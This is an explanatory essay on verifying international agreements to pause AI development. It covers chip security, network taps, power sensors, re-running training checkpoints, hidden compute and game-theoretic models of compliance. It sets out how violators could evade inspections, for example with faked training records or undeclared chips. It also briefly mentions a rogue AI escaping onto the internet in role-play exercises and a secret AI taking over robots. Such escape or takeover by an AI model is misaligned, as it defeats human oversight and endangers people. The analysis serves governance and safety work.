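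| Main costs | American lead; most jobs; a risk of catastrophe that Kokotajlo puts at about 15% | American lead; AI's future benefits; losses for industry and markets |

Governments would not have to choose between the plans immediately, because both begin with finding the chips and stopping large training runs. Players did something similar in about four of the roughly 100 role-playing exercises that Kokotajlo's team has run. After a rogue AI escaped onto the internet, they made an international agreement to shut down AI progress and then rebuild it slowly and openly. These games are weak evidence about real governments, since the same team wrote Plan A. Still, a halt of a few years would give both countries time to test their inspections before deciding whether to let anyone train a more capable AI.

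## How could outsiders verify what an AGI project is doing?

Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. For AI, this mostly means checking whether a country's declared uses of its AI chips are accurately described and within the rules, and whether it is also using chips for anything it has not declared.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, split each question in two. This gives inspectors four tasks:

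- Check that declarations are accurate, so that a company really trained the model it reported, with the code and data it reported.
- Check that the reported activity is allowed. A company might honestly declare a model that breaks the rules and hope that nobody notices.
- Check that nobody is doing undeclared work in a declared data centre.
- Check that nobody has a hidden data centre, or a large number of chips scattered over many small sites.

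A violator has to get past only one of these checks and will choose the weakest. If inspectors have a 90% chance of catching a violation at three of them and a 20% chance at the fourth, their chance of catching the violator is about 20%. Finding hidden data centres is partly a job for intelligence agencies. The other checks concern declared compute, meaning the chips and data centres that a state has reported and opened to inspection.

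Inspectors would track chips rather than electricity because high-end AI chips have fewer other uses, so they could leave most other businesses alone.

Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The MIRI treaty would require monitoring any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, so methods that work on the largest projects might not be precise enough to enforce it.

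### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways of checking, which they call layers. Each could in principle cover all four tasks, so inspectors could still use the others if one failed.

**Security features in the chips.** Secure boot makes a chip run only approved basic software, which can keep a signed record of what the chip does. Confidential computing seals off part of a chip so two parties can run an agreed program on secret data without revealing the data. Some of this exists already. According to *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, data centre operators can prove to outsiders that a chip is a genuine NVIDIA product with the latest security updates.

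Monitoring the chips gives a more direct view of the computation than any other layer. But the inspected party owns the chips, and a company from the same country may have designed them. Hardware security also has a poor record. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair such flaws in finished chips, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

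**Network taps** copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange, and inspectors compare the sample with the declared work. This is difficult because there is so much data. Links between individual chips carry terabytes per second, and tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Links between servers carry roughly 100 gigabytes per second, which would still fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Nobody yet has a complete method for showing from such a sample that the chips ran only the declared program.

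Analog sensors such as power meters can show whether chips are working harder than the declared work requires. But chips run at anywhere from under 1% to around 90% of their top speed, depending on the task, and the relationship between power and calculation is complicated. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests this approach on an NVIDIA H200, using recordings of training, ordinary use and non-AI work. Some of the recordings contain training hidden inside declared ordinary use, as a cheater might try. Monitoring 100,000 chips that belong to a government determined to fool the sensors would be much harder than this test on one chip.

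**Whistleblowers.** Large AI projects involve hundreds of people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. A state might watch its engineers and intercept their messages, so Baker and colleagues suggest that relevant employees regularly visit an office that the inspectors guard. Everyone would stay for the same length of time so that the visits wouldn't reveal who had reported something.

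**Interviews.** Inspectors could also question staff and look for contradictions. Better lie detectors would make this much more reliable, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them. One of the people behind Plan A, however, thinks faster progress on lie detectors would be good on balance.

**National intelligence.** Spies and intercepted communications can reveal violations without the other side's cooperation. National agencies have often told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, about violations they found this way.

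These last three layers need little new equipment and could start quickly. They could also expose people who tamper with chips or sensors. They work less well if only a few loyal and closely watched people know about the violation, and AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A developer could remove that training, but whoever removed it could then report the developer.

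Some of the verification layers could fail together. A small, loyal team would defeat both whistleblowing and interviews. Taps and sensors both depend on secure computers to analyse their data, so one flaw in those computers could disable both.

### One training run, step by step

Suppose both governments have allowed the earlier training run of 5×10^26 FLOP under Plan A. It would use 100,000 H100s for almost four months.

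The company first declares its code, its training data and the model's starting weights. During training it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model. It gives the inspectors a hash of each file, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but any change to the file would change the hash, so the company can't secretly replace the file later.

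Inspectors could visit a data centre and compare a random sample of its chips with a registry of owners and locations. They could also check the building for hidden rooms and install cameras to make sure nobody moves the chips. Satellite images help too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with companies' announcements and finds inconsistencies.

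During the run, power meters record how hard the chips are working. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The taps would hash all data that enters or leaves, and an auditor could later demand the data behind any hash.

Next, the inspectors pick pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. They repeat the training between each pair on secure computers and check whether they get roughly the same result. They have to pick the pairs after receiving the hashes, or the company could report the training between those pairs honestly and falsify the rest.

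If a share q of the segments is false and inspectors re-run n of them, the chance that they pick no false ones is (1−q)^n, so their chance of detecting a violation is 1−(1−q)^n. If 1% of the segments are false and inspectors re-run 300, the chance of detection is 1−0.99^300, or about 95%.

A company that saves a checkpoint every 17 minutes would divide this run into about 10,000 segments. Re-running 300 of them takes 3% of the original computation, or about 3,000 H100s for the same four months. With ten times as many checkpoints, the inspectors would need only 300 H100s, but the company would have to store ten times as much data.

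Small violations are much harder to catch. If only 0.1% of the segments are false, 300 re-runs have a 26% chance of finding one, and inspectors would need about 3,000 re-runs to get back to a 95% chance. Yet even 0.1% of this run is 5×10^23 FLOP, enough for a run 50 times the size at which the MIRI treaty requires approval.

The formula also assumes that re-running a false segment always exposes it. If re-running exposes it only half the time, the 95% chance of detection drops to 78%. Honest re-runs can give slightly different results, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order and so round them differently. Inspectors have to tolerate these differences, so a cheat can try to make false results look like normal variation.

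A project could also cheat by submitting code that copies finished weights out of the "training data" instead of training the model, or by joining records from two different runs. If only the join is false, sampling 300 of 10,000 segments has a 3% chance of finding it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend running tests that need little compute on every segment, such as checks for sudden jumps in the weights. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments.

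Even a perfect re-run shows only that the declared training took place. To look for undeclared work, inspectors compare the chip-hours the declared run needed with the chip-hours available. If the chips work at half their top speed, the run needs about 280 million chip-hours. If 100,000 chips were active for 150 days, they provided 360 million, and the company has to explain the other 80 million.

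This calculation depends heavily on how efficiently inspectors think the company uses its chips. If they assume the chips run at 50% of top speed but the company secretly gets 60%, it can complete the declared run in 280 million chip-hours and do another 10^26 FLOP of secret work, 100 times the maximum training run under the MIRI treaty. Inspectors could assume higher efficiency to be safe, but then honest companies with less efficient software would seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest offering such companies technical help.

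Finally, inspectors test the finished model. They check its hash against the last checkpoint and run agreed tests on a secure computer. Once customers are using the model, inspectors can re-run a random sample of their requests to check that the company hasn't substituted a different model. A capability ceiling like Plan A's depends on such tests, which are useful only if they measure the right thing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report for MIRI, warn that inspectors may remain unable to verify many important properties of AI systems even after engineers solve the security problems.

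### What exists now and what it would cost

Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras if governments let them in. A registry of existing chips would take less than a year to set up, though finding the millions of chips already in use could be difficult.

Scher and Thiergart also favor limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but very slow ones to the outside. People could still exchange text with a model running on them, but the group could not efficiently join a larger training run. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing technology, and Plan A proposes preparing similar conversions. The bandwidth limit would not enforce the MIRI treaty on its own, because 128 H100s at half speed could reach the treaty's maximum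 of 10^24 FLOP in about six months.

Other methods need more engineering. A chip could prove its location by exchanging signals with servers around the world and measuring the delay, but in 2024 a secure version was at least two years away. A device called a FlexHEG would put a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that could destroy the chip if somebody tampered with it. One version would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart describe would need years of research and development.

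| Method | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, chip counts and cameras | Now | Access to data centres |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Now, with some preparation | Small, loyal teams |
| Chip registry | Under a year | Finding chips already in use |
| Bandwidth limits | Minor changes to existing equipment | Small training runs |
| FlexHEG devices | One to two years, then a year to install | Possible hidden backdoors |
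| Secure location checks on chips | At least two years | Theft of a chip's secret key |
| Re-running training | Needs research and secure computers | Faked training records |
| Accounting for all computation with sensors | Research | Large margins of error |
| Proving from tapped data what code ran | Research | No complete method |

More recent estimates are fairly optimistic. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, finds that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, verifying compliance with rules on data centres appears possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates that the technology in Plan A would take one to two years. He has recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the field but may also be biased towards optimism about it.

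The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that it is possible, now or in the near future, to verify how much compute there is, where it is, and how it is divided between training and ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart are more doubtful about the last of these, because they think it would be difficult to tell training from ordinary use by measures such as power consumption if a well-resourced state were trying to deceive inspectors.

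All these estimates assume that people do the work. In early 2025, Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific problems they list were receiving little or no research. They mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for related hardware in 2025. There has been some progress since then. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a company that makes verification hardware, describes a test site with H100 servers where a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods and publishes its failures and successes.

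Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates that taps between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion data centre. Taps inside the data centre are harder, and operators would probably have to introduce them in stages. Precise power monitoring could need a sensor for every AI chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. Re-running training costs more still. The 3,000 H100s in the example would cost about $90 million, though this is only 3% of the price of the 100,000 chips they help to check.

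### How could inspections protect secrets?

An AI company would not want a foreign government to see its weights or algorithms, and no government wants to reveal its military work. Baker and colleagues propose "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that both sides can guard. The inspectors supply and secure the machines, while the inspected party controls the surrounding room and what leaves it. The cluster processes the company's data and might output only a yes or no.

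This would make it practically impossible to steal a model through the answers, because 300 yes-or-no answers contain at most 300 bits, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits. Britain's AI Security Institute has already tried a related method with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, using confidential computing to run safety tests.

The instruments could be used for spying or sabotage. To reduce that risk, both sides could agree on a simple, public design, keep the devices off the internet and take apart a random sample of them. Officials could escort inspectors at all times, as they do in nuclear inspections. Customers' conversations also need protection, because they may contain medical records or trade secrets. Large customers could store their own records, small ones could be exempt, and companies could delete the rest after a few days.

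These precautions leave several problems unsolved. Both governments have to trust the computers in the trusted cluster, but one government may suspect the company that designed the chips. Network taps can't read encrypted traffic unless somebody shares the key, and sharing it could make theft easier. Automatic tests find only what their designers thought to look for. Human inspectors could investigate anything odd, but they would remember what they saw. An AI auditor could investigate too and then have its memory wiped, if both sides could trust it.

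Military data centres may be the hardest to verify. Exempting them would give each government an obvious place to cheat, but including them would require each to allow its rival's instruments into classified sites. Baker and colleagues note that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear bases were, but a location reveals much less than a military AI's data and code.

### What limits on training compute miss

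A fixed limit on training compute weakens as algorithms improve, and it can also miss what developers do after the main training run. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to success. It would be better for the limit to include this compute, but the attempts can look much like ordinary use, so inspectors may have trouble measuring how much compute they take. Reinforcement learning also weakens the checks on training records. One of the best defences against faked records is to put the training data in a random order, but that is impossible when the model produces the data during training.

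Limits on training compute also don't restrict how much people use a finished model. Many models give better answers when they run for longer, and a company can run thousands of copies on the same problem. In four months, 100,000 H100s running existing models could do as much computation as the entire training run in the example without any of it counting toward the limit.

Developers can also divide training between several sites. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small data centres, because a developer could combine several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips for a large run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of methods for tracking chips, covers only specialised AI chips and leaves open whether developers could also use gaming chips or ordinary processors to break an agreement.

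Scher and Thiergart say that future agreements may have to cover reinforcement learning and the use of finished models. To monitor use, inspectors would have to know about every copy of a dangerous model, which is feasible only if security is good enough to keep the weights from leaving the data centre. Baker and colleagues doubt that inspections can keep a given AI capability out of reach indefinitely. They would use the delay to prepare defences, and possibly extend it by limiting chip production and large experiments with new algorithms.

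New ideas are the hardest thing to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can take environmental samples as well as count material, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes, but a researcher who thinks of a better algorithm leaves no such trace. Inspectors might notice if the researcher needs thousands of chips to test it, but otherwise they depend on people telling them about it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores ways to check limits on research itself, and says that studying these methods could also help people evade the limits.

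### What Plan A cannot verify

Even with perfect instruments, people would still have to decide what the readings mean. One critic of Plan A lists three judgements that no instrument can make for them:

- Is some unexplained computation an accounting error or part of a covert project?
- Is a company's safety case sound, or is it an elaborate excuse?
- Is a rival's ambiguous research result harmless?

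The critic points out that in the possible failures Plan A itself describes, the monitoring works but people don't act on what it finds. In these scenarios, regulators defer to the companies they oversee, officials underestimate the risks of a model they want to approve, or a leader decides to race ahead and dares the rest of the world to stop him.

Plan A's defenders can reply that it relies on incentives rather than good character. The critic accepts this for deliberate cheating, which the plan is meant to deter, but not for people who sincerely misread the evidence because they want a particular answer. The critic proposes that leaders commit to telling the truth, taking responsibility and repairing the harm they cause. That seems weak, since nobody can verify those promises either.

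Baker and colleagues suggest a more practical response to ambiguous evidence, in which inspectors ask for an explanation, then investigate, then demand more intrusive checks in one place, and only later call for a temporary shutdown or partial penalties. Neither side would have to treat every anomaly as a betrayal. It also helps that the inspectors come from a rival country, since Chinese officials would not be tempted to excuse an American company the way American officials might. The rivalry helps much less if both governments want the same profitable model and underestimate its dangers.

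## Could a secret project catch up with the monitored ones?

A covert project could keep improving its AI in an undeclared data centre while everyone else waits, and inspectors at the declared ones would learn nothing about it. Whether that ruins the agreement depends on how far the project can get with its hidden chips before somebody finds it.

The AI Futures Project thinks Plan A could survive a secret project. In Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the US and Chinese governments would locate 98.5% of existing chips, and a project using the other 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. A reader on the AI Futures Project blog quotes a passage from the scenario that puts a covert project's chance of winning at less than 10%.

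### How many chips could a state hide?

Most of the 98.5% is in giant data centres, and governments would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Because the two governments would also control the supply of new chips, a covert project would have to rely mostly on chips it diverted before the deal.

A reader quotes the underlying estimate in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*. The estimate is that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both countries carry out their plans competently. The reader gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip.

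The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the median is about 0.75% of the total. Alexander's 1.5% is slightly above the top of the range, which makes it closer to a bad case than a typical one. He also applies the 98.5% to China's own chips, and 1.5% of those would be much less than 1.5% of the world's total. In the branch where China cheats, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world's total.

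All of these figures depend on good records, and current public estimates are much less precise than that. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's compute, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million wide, or 15% of the 20 million then in the world. Intelligence agencies presumably know more, but they would need far more precise estimates to be confident that they were missing only 1.5%.

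Smuggling gives a rough idea of how many chips can evade controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is 3.3% of the same 20 million. Public allegations account for only about 300,000, and Epoch AI is almost certain that the true total is higher. But smugglers only had to get past export controls, while a covert project under Plan A would also have to get past American inspectors inside China, where there are none today.

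### Why would it take more than a decade?

Plan A's pause begins only about a year before developers would otherwise have built superintelligence, yet the scenario seems to imply that a covert project would need until about 2044 to build it. This baffled one reader, who asked why one year of work should take more than ten, especially when the covert project could read everyone else's published research.

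In the AI Futures Project discussion, one author replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that the covert project would have very little of it. About 100 million of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would otherwise have gone to AI research, so a covert project with 500,000 would have 1/200 of that research compute.

If research speed were proportional to compute, one year of work would take the secret project 200 years. If speed grew with the square root of compute, it would take about 14 years, which fits the reader's date of 2044. With the median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, the same square-root rule gives about eight years. The paper's model is much more detailed, but it also needs a rule for how research slows down when compute is scarce, which is hard to test over a 200-fold range of compute.

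Hidden chips may also wear out. A commenter believes most GPUs break after about five years of use. If so, a project that could not replace them would lose most of its compute long before 2044.

The figure of less than 10% is the chance that the project both stays undetected and makes progress fast enough. With invented numbers, a 30% chance of staying hidden and a 30% chance of then being fast enough would give a 9% chance of success. The two conditions are linked, since a slow project has more years in which to get caught. If intelligence services had a 10% chance of finding it each year, a 14-year project would stay hidden 23% of the time and a four-year project 66% of the time. So if the work takes less time than estimated, the chance of success is probably higher than estimated, because the project would be more likely both to stay hidden and to be fast enough.

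The risk from covert projects also depends on when the deal starts. *Additional research for Plan A* describes the outlook as very good if governments begin a year before AI fully automates coding, as they do in the scenario. Covert projects would be "much more worrying" if the deal came later, when AIs were already greatly speeding up AI research. The post also says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

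### A simple check

A project with 1.5% of the world's compute needs algorithms about 67 times as efficient (1/0.015 ≈ 67) to train what all the world's compute could train with the old algorithms. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, this takes ln 67 / ln r years. That is about 3.8 years if efficiency triples each year, and about 2.3 years if it grows sixfold. This is a separate calculation from the AI Futures Project's model.

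Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) got a similar result in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Using models released between 2012 and 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval roughly 5 to 14 months), which is a factor of 2.8 a year (1.8 to 5.3). Sixfold is a little above that range, but it is a reasonable fast case because the data end before AI systems did much AI research.

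| Hidden compute (of 200 million H100-equivalents) | Efficiency gain needed | Years at 1.5× a year | Years at 3× a year | Years at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million (1.5%, Alexander's figure) | 67× | 10.4 | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 million (0.75%, the median) | 133× | 12.1 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| 500,000 (0.25%, the scenario's branch) | 400× | 14.8 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

A project with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to catch up only if its algorithms improved by less than about 1.5 times a year. Progress could be that slow, because the usual rates of improvement describe an entire industry, in which thousands of people at many companies try out ideas and test the promising ones on enormous numbers of chips. A small secret team could try far fewer. Some improvements also work only in large training runs, and one commenter thinks about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale in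 this way.

In a comment thread, one of the scenario's authors guesses that if governments had dismantled the chip factories, a covert project with 100,000 GPUs might make its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient between 2030 and 2040. At that pace, a 67-fold improvement would take between 9 and 18 years. The decade estimate therefore assumes that a covert project improves its algorithms far more slowly than the industry does now.

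A small team might do better than that. Kyle Chan said in written testimony to a congressional committee that Chinese companies have turned to algorithmic and engineering solutions because they have less compute than their American competitors. A team that is short of chips has a strong reason to get more out of each one. By 2030 the project might not need many people either, because AIs could do much of the research, though they would have to share the hidden chips with the experiments.

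The comparison with the whole world's compute may also overstate the monitored projects' lead, because nobody trains one model on every chip in the world and the covert project only has to match the best single model. If the largest legal project had a fifth of the world's compute (an invented share), a covert project with 1.5% would need algorithms only 13 times as efficient, which would take 2.4 years at the threefold rate. Even a tiny share of 200 million chips is a lot of chips. At half speed, 500,000 H100s could complete the 5×10^26 FLOP training run from the earlier example in a little over three weeks.

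If the industry's rates do apply to a covert project, a long pause is much riskier than the AI Futures Project thinks. A project that started in 2030 could match the whole world's starting position around the end of 2033. Under Plan A, the monitored projects would by then be training better models with many more chips, and they would keep advancing until the pause in 2035. The covert project would then have five years to catch up while they made no further progress. Under a halt agreement, the monitored projects would stop advancing from the beginning, so governments would have to find the covert project within a few years or stop relying on the halt.

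### What could shorten the time?

A covert project could skip training by stealing model weights. If it stole an expert-level model from a monitored data centre, it would start at the capability ceiling and could use the model as a researcher. It would still have to run experiments and copies of the model on its own chips, so theft would help it catch up much more than get ahead.

Lohn (2026), in testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, says that China had limited motives for stealing AI until recently, but that this is changing because the leading models now give a tactical advantage in hacking. Outsiders cannot test Anthropic's Mythos, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. AI companies also hold lists of thousands of unfixed software vulnerabilities. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025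 report which found that thieves could steal models from the top AI data centres operating at the time, and probably from the most advanced ones under construction. Plan A's strict limits on outgoing data would make later theft harder, but would not recover anything a state had stolen before the deal.

Published research could matter even more, because it undermines the best argument for expecting a covert project to be slow. A small team may progress slowly if it has to discover everything itself. Under total research transparency, it could read about the whole industry's discoveries, so its progress should be estimated at roughly the industry's rate. The proposed solution is for the Consortium to slow algorithmic progress and add chips instead, which a covert project cannot copy. A commenter says co-author Romeo Dean conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation,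 since transparency alone would not slow research enough.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how much regulators can slow progress. The reader who imagined the dispute over an Indian company's research doubts that they could slow it by more than a factor of two. At half the threefold rate, a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would catch up in 7.7 years instead of 3.8, which is still less than a decade.

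Cheaper hardware would help a covert project only if it could get the new chips. At first this would be difficult because few factories make them, but production may not stay so concentrated. *The Economist*, quoted in the same discussion, cites a Reuters report that in 2025 a Chinese team completed a prototype of the machine that prints the most advanced chips, and that the government wants working chips from it by 2028. One reader of the AI Futures Project blog expects new kinds of analog computer to run today's best models on about 20 watts some time after 2030. That would make it almost impossible to monitor chips, but the prediction relies on laboratory results scaling up by many orders of magnitude.

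A state might also spread its training over many smaller sites. This slows training because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data over slow long-distance links. Consumer chips are also a poor substitute. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, delays and limited memory make small chips far less useful than their raw computing power suggests. Better methods for distributed training would weaken these obstacles, so governments would have to keep checking whether they were still effective.

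### What can intelligence services observe?

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to combine evidence from chip supply chains, electricity use, public information and whistleblowers. They could also demand inspections of suspicious sites at short notice. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so 500,000 of them would need as much as 350 megawatts before cooling, though newer chips need less power for the same work. Satellites can also photograph the construction of a large data centre.

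Researchers can already find a good deal without classified information. *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by the intelligence company Strider and the think tank SCSP, counted 856 organisations involved in building China's AI data centres and documented ties between at least 88 of them and the Chinese military, the defence industry or organisations under American sanctions. It also projected more than 750 exaFLOPS of computing capacity (750 billion billion operations a second), well above official targets. But China was not trying especially hard to hide these data centres, so the report provides little evidence of how well the same methods would find a covert one.

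AI will both help and hinder intelligence gathering. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, argues that AI will make technical surveillance cheap but will also flood the world with disinformation and noise, so human sources will become more important. AI may also help a state's counterintelligence service predict where foreign spies will operate. The best source on a covert AI project would probably be somebody who works there.

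The commenter who favours dismantling the chip factories thinks that, if this happened, espionage would be more than 70% likely to uncover a covert project. The authors also consider it very likely that somebody would detect a project of 500,000 H100-equivalents. By 2040 in the scenario, they are very confident that none exists. This confidence depends partly on lie detectors and other technology that nobody has built yet.

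Time might help the searchers even without new technology, because chips fail, leaders and staff change, and somebody may decide to talk. A project that succeeded in building a more capable AI would also have to turn it into power over other countries. The same commenter points out that building robots and drones would be conspicuous in a world with little advanced computing. It would be less conspicuous under Plan A, because the world would already be full of robots and data centres that a secretly built AI might try to take over.

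### Would a state sign just to slow its rival?

In the scenario, a covert project would not be worth attempting because it has less than a 10% chance of winning. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog objects that China might not need to win, since slowing the United States could be a goal in itself. China would then gain by signing Plan A and cheating, even if its secret project failed. The reader concludes that the chance of this is much higher than 10%.

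The 10% is the chance that a covert project succeeds, not the chance that a state attempts one, which could be far higher. The objection also conflates the benefits of signing with the benefits of cheating. If China wants to slow the United States, it can do that by signing and complying. Cheating adds only the small chance of winning, and it risks discovery, which could end the slowdown.

Plan A assumes that the other side will cheat as much as it can. Alexander's estimate of "north of a decade" already supposes that China has hidden every chip it could and is using them to train the most dangerous military AI possible. Even then, the agreement is meant to be worth having if the monitored projects solve alignment before the hidden one finishes. A later comment in the same thread describes the United States as giving up some of its lead in exchange for several years of alignment research,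 knowing that China will cheat at the margins and eventually leave. That description seems fair, but the trade is a good one only if the hidden project would take as long as Alexander estimates.

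## When would both governments gain more by complying than by racing?

A government that can cheat will compare what it expects from cheating with what it expects from complying. Researchers have modelled this choice as a game in which each side's best move depends on what the other does. Most of the numbers in these models are invented, but the models show which facts matter most.

### Is it dangerous to know how close a rival is?

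*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race without any agreement. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. If its safety level is 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a losing team gets 1 minus the enmity between teams, so at an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

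Information can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the model's formulas give a risk of disaster of zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. When both capabilities are public, the leader cuts precautions whenever the other team is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take large risks, and they win only against weak rivals.

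Part of this result can reverse when the teams are less hostile. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public.

In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to the older model, in which the team with the higher score always wins. In their version, a higher score only makes winning more likely, by an amount that depends on what they call decisiveness. A lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning when decisiveness is 6 and 98% when it is 20. They find that public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races, which in their main example means a decisiveness above about 6. Below that, cutting corners helps a team so little that even close rivals go back to being careful.

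Historical examples suggest that better information about a rival's progress can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, so the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 and learned that the Soviets had 4, so better information might have slowed that race. But when Washington learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that it was slightly behind, it sped up its satellite programme.

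A race to AGI might well be decisive, and the United States and China may be only about six months apart. Public information is most dangerous under these conditions in both models. But neither model includes the option of agreeing to stop, which inspections are meant to support. Inspections would still be dangerous if an agreement collapsed, because each government would know exactly how close the other was. That is a reason to prefer inspections that reveal little beyond whether a country is following the rules, and it counts somewhat against Plan A's total research transparency.

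### Gan's agreement game

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint, studies when two rivals would keep an agreement to pause AI development. Each country can pause or secretly advance, with these payoffs:

| | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Country pauses** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Country advances** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The payoffs are calculated from assumed values and risks. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the countries share equally unless one breaks out and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if only one develops AI and 40% if both do. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Each country therefore gets 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 if both pause and 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out successfully gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

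Without monitoring, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival pauses, a country gets a payoff of 3.2 by advancing and 2.5 by pausing. If its rival advances, it gets 1.0 by advancing and 0.6 by pausing. Both countries therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both paused.

Monitoring can change the outcome if it meets two conditions. Suppose that inspectors would discover a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the other country has w months to answer before it loses its position. This is the response window. The chance that the inspectors find nothing in time is e^(−mw). If they do find the breakout in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheat gets only the race payoff of 1.0. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

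2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)).

This simplifies to e^(−mw) ≤ 1.5/2.2, or m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/w, which is about 0.383/w. A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring.

The second condition is that monitoring must not reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds. Monitoring at m findings a month reduces the payoff by 27m, and cooperating instead of racing adds 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or about 6.9 months.

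Deterring cheating requires little monitoring. With a 12-month window, inspectors need to find secret advances at an average rate of only once every 31 months, which gives them a 32% chance of finding one in time. That is enough to deter cheating because a government would lose 1.5 if caught and gain only 0.7 if not. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would require a rate of about once every five months, and each country would lose 5.2 to the extra monitoring, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. So the agreement would deter a government that weighs the odds as Gan assumes, but would give poor protection against one that was overconfident or cared more about winning.

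### Why does the response window shrink?

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, the follower gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, but this helps less as the gap closes.

During the pause neither country's AI improves, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A country that breaks out later starts with the same AI but more compute, so it catches up faster.

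| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
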